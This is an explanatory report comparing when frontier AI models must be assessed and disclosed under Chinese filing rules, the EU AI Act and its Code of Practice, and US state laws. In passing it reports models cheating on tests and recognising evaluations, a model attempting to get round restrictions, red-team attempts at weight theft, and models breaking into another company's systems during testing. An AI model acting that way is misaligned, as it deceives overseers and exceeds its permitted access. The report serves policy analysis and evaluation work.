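# When Frontier AI Models Must Be Assessed: Approval Before Launch and Publication at Release

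## At what points can a model be assessed?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few companies build them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary EU code that deals with such models, was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to five to fifteen companies. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) used to train them. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP belongs to the class. Legislators worry mainly about large harms from help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and people losing control of the model itself. Several governments now require developers to assess these dangers, but at different times. The timing matters because what a developer can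 find out about a model changes between planning and release.

An assessment here means testing and analysis of what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards suffice. Much of the work involves giving the model a task that an attacker might give it and recording how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one such task called "The Last Ones". It simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the American company Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best averaged 16 steps.

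The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in, but left open whether it could beat a well-defended one. The model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing power, so it would probably have scored higher with more. Failures are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

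Besides measuring capability, assessors try to break through a model's safeguards and look at how it behaves when it acts on its own for long stretches. Assessing that behaviour has become harder. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, described models that cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them.

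### From plan to product

Before training starts there is no model to test, but the developer knows how much compute it intends to use, so it can tell whether the model will cross a legal threshold. It can also extrapolate from earlier models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) urged companies to do so, and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. Such extrapolation can be far off even when the trend is well measured. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not offer its curve as a forecast, but a developer who had planned safeguards around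 it would have been underprepared.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals ("snapshots" or "checkpoints") and can run automated tests on each. Training begins with pre-training, a long phase on text and other data, after which the developer shapes the model's behaviour, including its refusals. Tests on an early snapshot can therefore show the model's knowledge and skill, but not whether the finished product's safeguards will hold. Developers measure raw ability by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

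Tests that need people are too slow to repeat on every snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's public report on the model, describes a trial in which twelve PhD-level biologists each had 16 hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, with the model's help. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. Participants averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for a group using the company's previous best model, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The trial used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of the model. Anthropic compared the two versions' scores on automated tests and inferred that the later one was about as capable in this area. That inference is sensible, but the most realistic evidence about a finished model often comes from tests of a different version.

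The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model. Anthropic had previously allowed this as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. Because Mythos Preview had improved so much in training, the company added a 24-hour review before the model could act as an agent on internal systems. Staff ran about a dozen lightweight checks in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The review produced no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

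The check before internal use missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most, which appeared only in monitored use within the company. Anthropic says that very long working sessions are hard to simulate, the worst actions are rare, and a one-day limit led the team to focus on blatant failures. More time would not have revealed everything, because some behaviour shows up only when many people use a model for varied real work, and a check before internal use has to exclude most of those people.

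On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It decided against a general release. Partners bring tasks that the developer did not think of. For example, Anthropic reported that customers with early access to a later model, Claude Fable 5, ran their own tests on it. Independent evaluators and government institutes also tend to work before launch, often with little time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks, and many share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Small pilots can also easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, but the company's own monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses.

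Public launch is the first point at which the developer can test exactly what it will sell, the final snapshot with its safeguards on. One model may have more than one launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser blocks and goes only to vetted users. The company tested Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public would encounter. Launch-day testing cannot reproduce use by a very large number of people, some of them hostile. Anthropic reported that it had found no critical way past Fable's safeguards, but that finding covers only the searching done up to that day.

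Later updates can then make the assessment out of date, sometimes without a new product launch. When AISI reran "The Last Ones" on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the model finished the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. One response is to stop tying assessments to releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed four-week window. The non-profit designed the exercise to recur at intervals, whatever the companies launch. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have dropped out without the public learning of it.

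### Three questions about timing

People who argue about "testing before release" often have different rules in mind. The rules can differ on when the developer must assess the model, when and to whom it must show the results, and whether anyone can stop the release. These requirements are largely independent. A rule might require a company to finish its tests months before launch without requiring it to show anyone the results, or it might require the company to show them to a government that cannot stop the release.

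The American debate of 2026 conflated rules that stop releases with rules about showing models to the government. After Mythos Preview appeared, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order that followed in June as a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access. The study also compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them call for a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Rules that share these elements can still differ widely on when each should happen.

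Four words for what developers must do recur in this field, and the three questions separate them.

| | When must the assessment be done? | Who learns what, and when? | Can an authority hold back the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The duty need not involve an assessment | An authority learns that a model exists or will exist, possibly before training ends | No |
| Filing | Before a public launch | China's internet regulator receives documents, and often test access, before the launch | In form the provider only submits; in practice yes, where it must wait for the regulator to accept |
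| Approval before launch | Before the launch | An authority sees enough to satisfy itself before the launch | Yes |
| Publication at release | By the day of release | The public can read the assessment by that day | No |

Filing can be hard to distinguish from approval. If a provider must wait for the regulator to accept its papers before opening its service, it is in much the same position as one waiting for approval.

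### Why the law waits for the market

Rules about dangerous products usually take effect when a product goes on sale. METR's examples are crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. These products mainly endanger the people who buy or use them, so a check before sale comes before most of the harm. Market entry is also a practical point for assessment because it happens on a specific date and outsiders can see it.

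In the US state laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. EU law refers to placing a model on the market, which means a company making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The US definition seems to cover the release of Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April, although the model was never released to the public. It does not cover the six weeks of internal use before that. Engineers often call such use "internal deployment", although it is not deployment in the legal sense.

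Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to three assumptions that AI rules inherited from product law: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties start at market entry. These assumptions fit frontier models badly. Unlike a car awaiting its crash test, an unreleased model can help develop its successors. Its developer can use it to write code, run experiments and train other models, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set March 2028 as the target for a fully automated AI researcher. A model can also harm third parties during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety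 evaluation.

Other branches of law start earlier. METR points to nuclear technology and to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where security duties apply long before deployment. Drug companies must submit trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and they also need its approval to sell. METR still considers testing at launch probably necessary, because criminals can abuse a model through public access, but insufficient by itself. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

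That proposal makes it hard to set a date for the assessment. Kwon and Casper observe that internal models change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers demand. "Widespread" is also a matter of degree. If legislators give up market entry as the trigger, they need another that companies can recognise and regulators can verify, such as a quantity of compute, a number of users or a fixed interval.

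In China, a model must be assessed before a service using it opens to the public, and the assessment must be filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can refuse the filing. In the EU, assessment continues throughout the model's life, starting with pre-training according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (general-purpose AI models). The European Commission's code requires a full assessment at least before the model enters the market. The developer reports confidentially to the Commission's AI Office but does not need its consent to launch. California, New York and Illinois require publication by the day of deployment, and they also let the developer launch without permission.

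## What must happen in China before a service opens to the public?

China's first filing rules for algorithms let companies launch a service before filing. The rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or ranks search results. Article 24 gave providers ten working days after starting a service to report their name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The duty applied only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that let people spread views or organise.

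Rules from late 2022 on "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, voices and images, repeated these duties and extended them to companies that supply the technology. For example, the Chinese company Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and once for its business customers, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers experienced in guiding companies through filing.

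The timing of assessments changed after ChatGPT's release. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required every provider to submit a security assessment before opening to the public (Ye, 2023, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, Reuters). The assessment, a type created in 2018 for new technologies, would also have involved the police.

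The final rules, the Interim Measures of July 2023, look much milder. Article 17 requires a security assessment only from services with the same two properties, public opinion and social mobilization. It sets no date for the assessment and refers to other "relevant state provisions". For filing, it refers to the 2022 rules, which allow ten working days after launch. Someone who read only these two texts could conclude that the CAC had dropped the idea of a check before launch.

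In practice, the CAC still ran the check, but without the police. The narrower scope also made less difference than the wording suggests. According to Bit Wise, officials generally count any chatbot or image generator open to the public as able to influence opinion, and industry insiders said that some products meant only for businesses had to file too. Services not offered to the public fall outside the Measures. The filing requirement therefore depends on a model's audience, so a hospital's chatbot can need a filing while a far more capable model kept in the laboratory does not. EU law uses training compute instead.

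### How a filing works

Bit Wise conducted the interviews between April and June 2024. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points and described a procedure that kept changing, so the details below may vary by company or province.

A company normally starts with the algorithm filing, which dates from 2022. It fills in an online form and attaches its self-assessment, which the lawyers considered largely a formality. A product for the public then goes through a second, much harder procedure, which lawyers call the large-model filing, although the CAC does not use that name. The lawyers disagreed about whether the company starts this filing or waits for the CAC to ask.

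For the large-model filing, the company first tests the model itself. It then submits a security self-assessment report, along with the user service agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can try the model before it opens to the public. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies, though they could not say which. No official account describes what the testers ask, but everyone interviewed agreed that the content of the model's answers matters most.

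If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model by training it further on selected examples, and the officials test it again. This can take several rounds, and some companies may spend a long time repeating the process. Lawyers gave conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices run their own tests or merely forward the papers to Beijing. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) describes a provincial review followed by a national one. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures and so has some interest in making them look difficult.

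A company that passes receives a filing number. Provincial offices announce new filings as they happen, and the CAC compiles them into national lists, which it published every two months in 2026. A live application must show, in a prominent place or on its product page, the name and number of the filed model it uses. Officials also seem to stay in touch with providers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

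### What the national standard tests

The published standard for the self-assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but the standard's introduction ties it to filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among its drafters.

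The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It requires the main test bank to contain at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
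| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, endangering health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance in medicine | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them in the first two groups. The provider can divide the 870 questions beyond the minimums as it likes.

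Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank at random, put them to the model and have people judge the answers. They then repeat the test with a second random draw of at least 1,000 questions, using software such as keyword filters and classifiers to judge the answers. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A second part of the method checks what the model refuses to answer. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything near politics, because the standard requires that set to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

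The standard also sets pass marks for training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, and 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. The keyword library used for much of this filtering must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week. Providers also need people's consent to train on their personal information, and must not infringe intellectual property. In a note to its translation, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

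The pass marks for answers are all averages across risks, so a model could fail completely on one risk and still meet the standard. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions for the main bank, 50 of them about promoting terrorism, and the model gives a prohibited answer to all 50. That lowers its score by about 2.5 percentage points, so it can still score well above 90%. In a refusal set of 500 questions with the minimum of 20 on terrorism, failing all 20 lowers the score by about four points, which is also just within the limit. An average is a poor measure where one detailed answer could do great harm, although the officials who test the model by hand may well be stricter, and keyword filters catch some of what the model gets wrong.

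The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. A question about growing a dangerous virus could fit under terrorism, endangering health or "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a provider may include some, and officials may ask their own. Such questions would test whether a chatbot gives out a recipe, but not how much the model could help somebody who worked with it for three days, as Anthropic's trial with biologists did, or how far it could get through a network on its own, as AISI's simulated attack did. The method also does not call for testing a version without safeguards. The standard does require providers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and audit their code, but those measures guard against tampering with the model.

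Weak and very strong models therefore take the same test, and a very strong model may pass more easily because it more reliably follows instructions about what not to say.

### Applications built on a filed model

Most companies that put AI into a product use someone else's model instead of training their own, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). If that model already has a filing, the company only needs to register its application with the local cyberspace office, which gives the application an "online launch number". Applications registered in May and June 2026 included customer service for the taxi platform Didi, the NetEase Youdao dictionary and a wellbeing app from a hospital in Jiangsu.

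A company that registers does not need a review of the underlying model's training, but it still has to show that it filters what users type and what the model answers. The local office may also ask for test accounts and corrections. China has no single national list of required documents, so the applicant has to ask its own province what to submit.

According to Sabio, the lighter route depends on leaving the filed model unchanged. A company can write its own prompts and build its own interface. It may also be able to supply the model with documents from a knowledge base, though Sabio advises checking that with the local office first. The company will probably need the full filing if it changes the model's weights, even by light fine-tuning, or if it connects its app to a foreign model without a Chinese filing. In practice, the rule on foreign models excludes most American models from public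 apps in China.

The number of filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives 190 for August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the regulator's figures for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August 2026. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

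| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Providers completed 446 filings in all of 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Local offices registered 46 applications in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 224 in September and October, when there were 133 new filings.

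The CAC does not publish refusals, so these counts of services that passed don't measure how hard it was to pass. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of them with a filing. That share is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

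### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, disagree about how close this system is to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan says regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding "their official acceptance of registrations until they felt satisfied" with a model's safety. On Zhang's account the state mostly keeps a list of registrations, whereas on Sheehan's it decides which models the public can use and could one day apply that power to dangers other than forbidden speech.

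The wording of the law supports Zhang. Article 17 uses the word "filing" (*bei'an*), and Chinese drafters have other words for permission. The difference appears in a draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China released for comment in July 2026 (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). Under that draft, nobody may run an internet information service without the telecoms regulator's approval. A commercial telecoms service also needs a licence, which the regulator must decide to grant or refuse. By contrast, the operator makes a filing with the police within 30 days after going online, so filing in this ordinary sense does not prevent a launch.

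In practice, filing a large model appears to involve more than adding it to a list. Officials try the model through test accounts before the public can use it, ask for changes, review it in a second round, and issue the filing number only when they are satisfied. The penalties also suggest that filing is more than record-keeping. Sabio notes that a 2026 national campaign against abuses of AI applications targeted missing filings and registrations. In its first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Some of those products may have had filings but broken content rules, so the figure is not a count of unfiled launches. Still, it is about nine times the number of filings and registrations completed by the end of June, which suggests that many products reach the public without passing any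 check.

Sheehan's reading therefore fits the large-model filing better, and Zhang's fits the algorithm filing. The newer registration of applications is somewhere between the two, since local offices handle it, as Zhang describes, but can test the product and ask for corrections. The disagreement may come partly from lawyers using "filing" to mean different procedures. Much of the evidence for Sheehan's view comes from a few anonymous interviews from 2024, although Sabio's account from August 2026 agrees with them on the main point.

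The system's informality gives officials an advantage that a proper licensing law might remove. A company that is still correcting its model has no refusal to challenge, whereas an applicant for a telecoms licence is either approved or refused. The company also cannot look up what the officials' own tests require.

### New rules, updates and open weights

In 2026 China added assessments for particular kinds of service. Rules on AI companions and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) lists safety assessments among the requirements. The September and October filings include one service of this kind.

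The July draft on internet services would also put the security assessment for opinion-shaping services into a higher-ranking regulation, as CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) explains. Its new section on AI mostly covers labelling AI-generated content and curbing the misuse of recommendation algorithms. According to the regulator's summary, reprinted in Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the section also strengthens the response to "larger" safety risks from AI. That phrase could cover the dangers the national standard leaves out, but the summary does not define it.

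China may also start sorting services by risk. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC could hardly keep up with the filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. In July 2026 the committee behind the national standard published a draft for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. Comments are open until September 2027, according to China Briefing, so any effect on filing is unlikely to come soon.

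There are few rules for models that change after filing. Article 17 requires providers to update their filings, and under the standard they should repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates, a term it doesn't define. Sabio warns customers that a filing may not cover every later version of a model, and that a new function, such as letting the model act as an agent, may call for a fresh assessment. But the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when its list had more than 1,100 services. Companies surely updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates seem to leave no trace in the public record. An update can make a model markedly more capable, as AISI found when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and such an update could also go unrecorded.

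Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Sabio, a company that runs such a model as a public service in China generally needs a full filing, even if somebody else trained it. It is less clear whether a developer needs a filing to publish the weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface "etc.", and uploading a file of weights does not fit that description well. If the CAC reads the rules the same way, a developer can publish its weights before it has any filing, but needs one before opening its own chatbot to the public. This is an inference from definitions, and no CAC ruling confirms it.

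The CAC accepts filings for models that run on the user's phone, and accepted ten between July and October 2026. For these models, the standard requires a keyword filter on the device, safety logs, and updates whenever the phone goes online. A developer who publishes weights cannot be sure that any of these measures will be in place, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter.

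## What does EU law require before, at and after market entry?

The first EU deadline can pass before a model exists, whereas a Chinese company needs a filing when it opens a service to the public. The EU rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Its strictest requirements for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These requirements bind the provider, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

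### Notice to the Commission

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the condition for systemic risk, which in practice means training with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must do so "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*, online edition as of 27 July 2026).

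Notice can therefore fall due before training ends, because companies set compute aside in advance, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the date earlier still. A company should estimate the total compute before it starts the main training run, and notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the company has to keep tracking its compute, because further training can push the model over the threshold.

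The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the company calculated it, including any approximations. It need not include test results, which cannot exist for an untrained model. According to the recital, the notice lets the AI Office see which models are coming and start talking to their developers early, which is especially important for models with open weights because the rules may be harder to enforce after their release.

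Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission, but not to wait for an answer before it trains or sells the model. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can then classify the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. In that case the provider's duties count from the day the model met the condition, so staying silent does not delay them. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, leaving out trade secrets.

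A provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. According to the European Commission, it can do this by showing that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and can use benchmark results or, before training, forecasts of them. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs them still poses a risk to manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, those duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

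Such objections could become common. The legal test is how a model compares with the most advanced ones of its time, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. In a statement at the start of the chapter, they urged the Commission to update the threshold or set up a quick way to contest it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

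### Duties that last as long as the model

Article 55 contains the main safety duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attack.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run". Small experimental runs before it do not count. Any later work the provider does on the model, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle, so a company cannot avoid its duties by calling an early snapshot or a later update a different model. The provider must assess risks throughout this period, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines do not specify the length of the intervals.

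The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A court might disagree that duties begin at pre-training, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. The same dispute affects models that a company uses only internally.

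### The Code's timetable

Most of the precise dates come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows one way of meeting the Act's requirements. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The deadlines below come from Article 52 and the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They are applied here to an example company preparing its first model with systemic risk. The company estimates on 1 March 2027 that the model will cross the threshold, notifies the Commission on the last permitted day and launches in the EU on 1 December.

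| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Without delay, at most two weeks after the company knows | 15 March 2027 |
| Company confirms its safety framework | Within four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before market entry | 12 April |
| AI Office receives the framework | Within five business days of confirmation | 19 April |
| Lighter evaluations | At trigger points that the company chooses | During training and afterwards |
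| Full risk assessment | Before market entry | Before 1 December |
| AI Office receives the Model Report | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | 1 December, or 22 December |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | 1 June 2028 |

The framework describes how the company manages risk in general, and it can cover several models. It sets out "tiers" of capability, the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The framework is "confirmed" when the company's own management approves it, and this step does not involve the AI Office's consent. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after market entry, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no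 longer works or that the company has not been following it.

If a company plans its compute well ahead, the four-week deadline comes long before launch. The two-week rule matters when a company discovers late that its model will cross the threshold, for instance because it adds more training at the end. Since the company has five business days after confirming its framework to send it to the AI Office, the office may then receive it only about a week before launch.

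During development, the company runs lighter evaluations, which can be automated and need not meet the Code's quality standards for full ones. The company chooses what triggers them, such as a period of time, an amount of compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users or access to new tools. A trigger based on users could lead to a check like Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use of Mythos Preview. The Code sets no minimum number of these evaluations, so a company could choose few trigger points, but it has to justify its choice in the framework, where the AI Office can read it.

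### The full assessment and the decision to launch

Before the model enters the market, the company must complete a full assessment. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three are largely the dangers that China's standard does not explicitly list.

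The methods must be at least state of the art, and the tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. A company that uses no independent outside evaluators has to justify this in its report. Companies may reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so a slow trial with human participants on an earlier snapshot of the model, such as Anthropic's with biologists, could count. There is no minimum gap between the end of the assessment and the launch.

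The Code also governs what happens if the results are bad. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities and for safeguards that people find ways around. If the risks are too high, they must hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it, as necessary. Each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote.

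### The Model Report

The company sends its findings to the AI Office in the Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability. Other parts describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, what it plans to do with the model over the next six months, and any reports by outside evaluators that the company is free to share. The company may redact only what national security laws require.

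The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model enters the market. A company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report explains why the company finds the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what would make that judgement wrong. It also covers anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks. The company can leave the detailed test results, the samples and the description of the safeguards for the full report, so the AI Office may not see most of the evidence until three weeks after launch.

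A report submitted on time may still arrive on launch day, leaving the AI Office no time to check it before people start using the model. The office's best opportunity to influence a launch comes earlier, through the notice, the framework and any informal talks with the company. Launching elsewhere first postpones the deadlines tied to EU market entry, but not the deadline for notice, which runs from when the company learns about the compute.

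Most of this information stays confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details.

### Updates and monitoring after release

The company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. These grounds include serious incidents, near misses, much better test methods, and material changes in the model's abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. If the company has not deliberately changed the model, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to make the update. If it is releasing a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must finish the full assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market.

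This rule addresses a problem that barely appears in the Chinese filings. A signatory that offered EU customers an improvement like the one AISI measured in Mythos Preview would probably have to reassess the model first. The AI Office might still not receive the new report until after the update was released, because the signatory has five business days to share it and may again qualify for the 15-business-day delay.

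The six-month interval applies only to the company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. With new models arriving as often as they did in 2026, many may no longer be among their company's most capable by the time a second report would be due.

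Monitoring continues until the company retires the model. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws and watching for the model's use in known malware. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. They need not grant this access for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

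Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

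A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then reports again at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code applies these duties throughout the model's life cycle, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models seems to belong in the five-day category, even though it happened in testing.

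### Companies that have not signed

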